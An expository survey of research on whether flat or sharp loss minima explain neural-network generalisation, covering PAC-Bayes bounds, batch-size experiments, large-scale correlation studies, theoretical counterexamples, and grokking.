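### Random noise and PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") use random noise instead of rounding. Before seeing the data, choose a cloud of networks centred on some weights w0, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each weight. After training, move the cloud to the trained weights w. With 95% confidence, the average test error of the networks in the moved cloud is at most their average training error plus

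√((|w − w0|²/(2σ²) + c)/(2n))

where c is a small logarithmic term, about 9 for 50,000 examples. A flat minimum tolerates more noise before the training error rises. This allows a larger σ, which makes the bound tighter.

The extra condition is that the weights must end up close to w0. Watson and colleagues found that noise of about 0.0045 per weight already raised a ResNet-18's loss steeply. At that noise level, the second term is below 100% only if the weights are within about 2 units of w0. Yet two models they trained from the same starting point ended 15 units apart, so at least one had moved 7.5 units or more.

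In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds on test error below 100% by searching for a distribution of weight noise that gave a low bound. But such a bound applies to the average error of networks with that noise added, not to the error of the trained network. It also doesn't establish that the flatter of two networks is better, because the network with the higher bound can still have the lower test error.

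### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar and colleagues revived interest in flatness with an experiment on batch size. They trained six classifiers with Adam until the loss stopped improving, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training data, and repeated each run from five random starting points. They measured sharpness with the box search that Wang and colleagues later used for private training, again multiplying the result by 100.

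| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
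| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Large batches gave lower test accuracy and much sharper minima in all six cases. Test accuracy didn't peak and then fall during training, so stopping early would not have closed the gap. Even the sharp minima were steep in only about 5% of directions.

The experiment varied batch size, which could affect sharpness and accuracy separately. Larger increases in sharpness also didn't always come with larger drops in accuracy. On the digits, sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while for the shallow network on CIFAR-100, sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. In preliminary trials, Keskar and colleagues also found that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) and adversarial training narrowed the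 accuracy gap, even though the minima stayed relatively sharp.

### Thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, varied seven training settings to try to avoid such coincidences. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values per setting, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They aimed to stop every network at the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone could predict the generalisation gap.

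They then tested more than 40 measures by rank correlation, which compares networks in pairs. The correlation is 1 if the measure orders every pair correctly by generalisation gap, −1 if it gets every pair wrong, and 0 if it does no better than chance. They computed it among networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged over all the settings. This matters because a measure that detects only a network's depth and otherwise orders networks at random would have a correlation of 0.36 over all the networks, but an average of only 0.11 over single settings.

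The table shows two sharpness measures based on the largest change to the weights that keeps training error at or below 10%. The first divides the length of the weight vector by the size of that change. The second scales changes to the size of each weight and takes the inverse of the largest.

| Setting that changes | Weight length ÷ largest move | Inverse of largest scaled move |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.57 |
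| Dropout | −0.36 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Average of the seven | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Sharpness measures did best overall. The better one averaged slightly above the true generalisation gap with random noise of 0.02 added, which averaged 0.49. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly. The number of weights had a negative correlation because larger networks usually had smaller gaps, the opposite of what a bound based on counting weights would suggest.

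This became the best evidence for the link, but *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) challenged the averaging, because a good average can hide a setting where the measure consistently fails. In the dropout row, for example, the first sharpness measure has a correlation of −0.36, which means it puts about 68% of pairs in the wrong order. If sharpness caused poor generalisation, it should predict the gap whichever setting changes. The paper therefore scored 24 measures by their performance in the worst conditions, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, and none did better than chance.

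Sharpness failed this test. The test is harsh, because a single unusual setting can make a useful measure fail, but it is a reasonable one for an explanation.

Some later studies report that new measures correlate strongly with performance on new data, but they tune each measure on the same networks they use to test it. *ASAM* tried radii from 0.000005 to 1 for both ordinary and adaptive sharpness, and kept the radius with the highest correlation for each. Zhang and colleagues, whose Rényi sharpness measures how unevenly curvature is spread, likewise report the order with the highest correlation for each task. Rényi sharpness had higher correlations than the other measures, but this result would be more convincing if they had chosen the order on one set of networks and tested it on another.

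### Lower curvature without better accuracy

A different approach is to change the sharpness directly and see whether test accuracy follows. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99% training accuracy. They used batches of 100 and of 5,000, and several ways of lowering the largest eigenvalue:

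- Raising the learning rate lowered the eigenvalue at both batch sizes. Test accuracy improved with small batches but levelled off with large ones.
- Raising the learning rate and the batch size together, in proportion, lowered the eigenvalue and left test accuracy unchanged.
- A larger radius for SAM lowered the eigenvalue at both batch sizes. It improved accuracy with small batches, but with large ones it gave no improvement and sometimes a slight loss.
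- Very heavy dropout lowered the eigenvalue and made accuracy worse.

By contrast, with large batches, batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's values using averages over the batch) improved accuracy at high learning rates without reliably lowering the eigenvalue.

The edge of stability explains the large-batch result on learning rates. In that regime the largest eigenvalue stays near 2/η, so it mostly reflects the chosen learning rate η. Kaur and colleagues computed the eigenvalue on part of the training data, and they note that their results may not hold for other measures, such as the trace. But the largest eigenvalue limits how much a small step of a given length can raise the loss, so their experiments show that robustness to such steps can improve without any gain on new data.

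### Larger models and reversed correlations

Most of these studies used small image datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness, which accounts for rescaling of the weights, on larger models. They looked for a correlation with test error and for a weaker pattern in which the flattest models do well even if some sharp ones do too.

The first group was 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, so in some cases the flattest models had the highest test error.

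They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness didn't predict which versions did best on ordinary test images. On sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs, the flatter versions consistently did worse. High learning rates during fine-tuning are a likely reason, since they lead to flatter solutions but also erase more of what CLIP learned from its much larger original dataset.

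The third group held everything fixed except the random seed. Fifty copies of the language model BERT, all fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. In one category of sentences designed to catch shallow reasoning, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. Sharpness did not predict which copies would fail, and the correlation never rose above 0.04.

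Training of large models often stops well short of a minimum, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatness correlated strongly with better performance on new data. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on how they computed sharpness. For the transformers it fell as low as −0.68. Learning rate explains much of this pattern, because it correlates closely with sharpness within each group but can help or hurt performance on new data, depending on the task.

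They also studied a linear model in which the right measure is known. Each input feature has two weights, u and v, whose product β is the feature's overall weight. When sharpness is rescaled so that it doesn't depend on how β is split between u and v, average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute values of the βs, and worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value.

These measures of flatness can rank solutions in opposite orders. With four features, β = (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 1 and a largest value of 1, while β = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) has a sum of 1.6 and a largest value of 0.4. A low sum is the better sign if only a few features matter, and a low maximum is better if all of them matter about equally. Even the better-suited measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss on a problem where 90% of the true weights were zero.

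### Flat networks that memorise

Theoretical examples can show when flatness does not guarantee good results on new data. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) used a task with 30 inputs, each either 1 or −1, where the correct output is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 of the roughly one billion possible examples and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. Whether flatter networks did better on new data depended on small details of the network's design.

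| Design of the network | Do all the flattest minima do well on new data? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms in the first layer | No | No |
| Bias terms and a simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its input. It makes memorising possible because it can raise a unit's threshold until only one training example switches the unit on. With one such unit per example, the network fits all 100 examples and outputs zero for everything else.

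This network is as flat as possible. When every error is zero, the trace is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. For one active unit, that squared length is

a²·31 + z²

where z is the unit's value, a is its outgoing weight, and 31 is the squared length of the input with the bias included. The product a·z must be 1 or −1 to give the right answer, so the lowest possible value is 2√31, or about 11.1. This is the two-weight calculation again, with the minimum where the two terms balance. The trace is then 22.3, and a network with four active units that has learned the actual rule reaches exactly the same value. The Hessian describes the training loss, so it carries no information about outputs on examples outside the training set.

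These networks do differ in the length of their weight vectors. If the units respond to exactly one of the billion inputs, the squared length is about 113,000 for the memorising network and 68 for the four-unit network. A PAC-Bayes bound centred on zero weights would therefore be much tighter for the four-unit network, though the trace doesn't distinguish the two. Wen and colleagues note that theorems linking flatness to generalisation in general networks typically also include terms for the size or number of the weights.

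With bias terms, SAM on single examples found much flatter solutions than gradient descent with weight decay, but they did much worse on new data and began to deteriorate after 4,000 epochs. With the simplified layer normalisation, SAM found networks that generalised almost perfectly. A memorising network would have been equally flat, so something besides the final sharpness must have led SAM to the networks that generalised.

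### Flat minima in convex problems

Flatness can also fail without the complicated loss surfaces of neural networks. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) proved that it can fail when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. They used a strict definition of flatness, in which the loss stays at exactly zero within a distance ρ of the minimum.

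In their example, each of n training examples switches each of 2ⁿ weights on or off at random, and one extra weight is always on. If s is the length of the part of the weight vector that an example switches on, its loss is

½·max(s − ρ, 0)²

With 10 training examples there are 1,024 weights, and each example switches each weight on or off at random. There is a 63% chance that at least one weight is off in all 10 examples. If that weight is 1 and the rest are zero, the training loss is zero and stays zero after any move of length up to ρ. But a new example switches the weight on half the time, so with ρ = 0.1 the average loss on new data is about 0.2, half the highest loss possible in the allowed region.

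Setting only the extra weight, to exactly ρ, gives a sharp minimum, because any further increase raises the loss at once. This minimum still has zero loss on every possible example.

Setting all the weights to zero gives a minimum that is flat and perfect on new data, so flatness can't distinguish the good solution from the bad one in this example. Schliserman and colleagues therefore asked which one a flatness-seeking method finds. They studied gradient descent on the worst loss within a radius r, the objective that SAM approximates, and built a version of the problem in which each step moves the weights in a new, perpendicular direction.

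If r exceeds ρ by 0.1 and the learning rate is 1, each step has a length of 0.1. A hundred perpendicular steps add up to a distance of 1, far enough to reach the bad minimum. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD provably do well on problems of this kind. SAM can fail too, because it scales even a tiny gradient up to its full radius, so a negligible term in the loss can steer it. It can also stop at a sharp minimum when a flat one exists.

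This is a worst case, since the number of weights must grow exponentially with the number of examples, and 100 examples would need about 10³⁰ weights. The bad results for the flatness-seeking methods also require a radius larger than the flat region. The proof rules out a general guarantee that flat minima do well on new data, but it gives no estimate of how often they fail in practice.

### Sharper networks that do better

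Ordinary training can also produce sharper networks that do better on new data. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times with each of six methods, using the same ten sets of starting weights and data orders for every method. They measured sharpness in ways that account for the rescaling of layers, including the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness (lower means flatter for both).

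| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100.0% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 100.0% | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 100.0% | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100.0% | 80.2% | 0.13 | 89 |
| Data augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Data augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

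The baseline was the flattest and did worst on new data. Networks trained with augmentation did best and were about 100 times sharper. Even SAM, which is designed to find flat minima, raised both measures. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, SAM alone slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm and still improved accuracy.

Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function the network has learned. They trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but the networks became sharper as the gap narrowed.

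Confidence may explain much of this. Like adaptive sharpness, relative flatness falls as a classifier becomes more confident. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trace this to the factor 1 − |p|² in its simplified formula, where p is the list of predicted probabilities. With two classes, lowering the network's confidence from 99.9% to 90% makes that factor about 90 times larger. The baseline network fitted its training images perfectly and probably became very confident about them, while augmentation makes the task harder and so may keep confidence lower. Mason-Williams and colleagues also gave all the methods the same training budget, so the networks could finish at different training losses. Jiang and colleagues tried to remove that difference.

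Confidence also explains why the loss can be flat where the network is wrong. Walter and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Near a correctly classified example, flatness limits how quickly the loss can rise, because a small change to the last layer's input has the same effect as a small change to its weights. But strong attacks often pushed the input out of this neighbourhood into another broad flat region, where the network was confident of the wrong answer.

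### More data makes minima sharper

Larger datasets improve accuracy, so if flatness explained generalisation, one might expect networks trained on more data to have flatter minima. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* tested this by estimating the volume of the low-loss region around each network's trained weights. It measured how far the weights could move in each of 500 random directions before the training loss exceeded 0.1.

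One comparison measured the loss on 60 images of handwritten digits. Networks trained on larger sets also fitted those 60 images and did far better on new ones, even though the low-loss region around them was much smaller than the region around networks trained on the 60 alone. The basic digit network reached 97.7% accuracy after training on all 60,000 images and 67.5% after training on 60.

Gradient descent on the 60 images never found the better solutions, which fits the idea that training tends to end in large regions. Adding data shrank the regions around the poor solutions faster than those around the good ones, until the good solutions had the largest regions. For the digit network, the distance to the edge of the region was proportional to the number of examples to the power −0.18, so a thousand times as much data shortened it by a factor of about 3.6. For a similar network on CIFAR-10,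 the distance became about ten times shorter.

Sharp minima don't necessarily do well on new data. Adding wrongly labelled examples shrank the low-loss region around the minimum much more than adding correct ones, and the networks trained on wrong labels did badly on new data. Probably most sharp minima do badly and a few do very well. When the data was fixed and only the batch size changed, or SAM replaced the ordinary optimiser, the networks with larger regions did better, as in the experiments of Keskar and colleagues.

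The volume estimates are imprecise because, in a space with very many dimensions, the calculated volume depends almost entirely on the longest of the 500 distances. For image classifiers, the differences between networks were much larger than this error. On two small artificial tasks, however, they were about as large as the differences between random seeds, and the pattern sometimes reversed.

The clearest evidence that a network can become simpler without its minimum becoming flatter comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts doing well on new data only much later. In a network trained on arithmetic with remainders after division by 97, the low-loss region shrank steadily between 500 and 5,000 epochs, while test accuracy rose sharply and training loss hardly changed. Other studies have found that networks in this situation end up with a simple method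 based on the cyclic structure of remainders, and that they become more compressible as they learn it. The description-length argument may therefore be right about simple networks even when their minima are not flat.

### New data and bad updates

None of these studies measured how much a bad update raises the loss. The formula ½dᵀHd links the two questions, but d means something different in each. For an update, d is the change the optimiser makes to the weights. For new data, d is roughly the shift between the minimum of the training loss and that of the loss on new data, and this shift can be smaller where the curvature is higher.

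In the calculation behind soft rank, which assumes a calibrated model, the two effects cancel. With 10,000 training examples, each direction adds about 0.00005 to the loss on new data, whatever its curvature. But a bad update that moves the weights by 0.1 along one direction raises the loss by 0.005 if the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 if it is 100.

The theoretical examples also show that a minimum can be robust to small perturbations without doing well on new data. In the convex problem, any step shorter than ρ from the bad flat minimum leaves the training loss unchanged. The memorising network and the four-unit network have the same trace, so small random noise raises their training losses by about the same amount, although only the four-unit network has learned the rule.

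The better sharpness measure in Jiang and colleagues' study and the adaptive sharpness that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested also differ from real updates, because they scale the change in each weight to that weight's size. The strong correlations in the first study are therefore poor evidence that low curvature limits the damage from updates, and the weak correlations in the second are not evidence against it.
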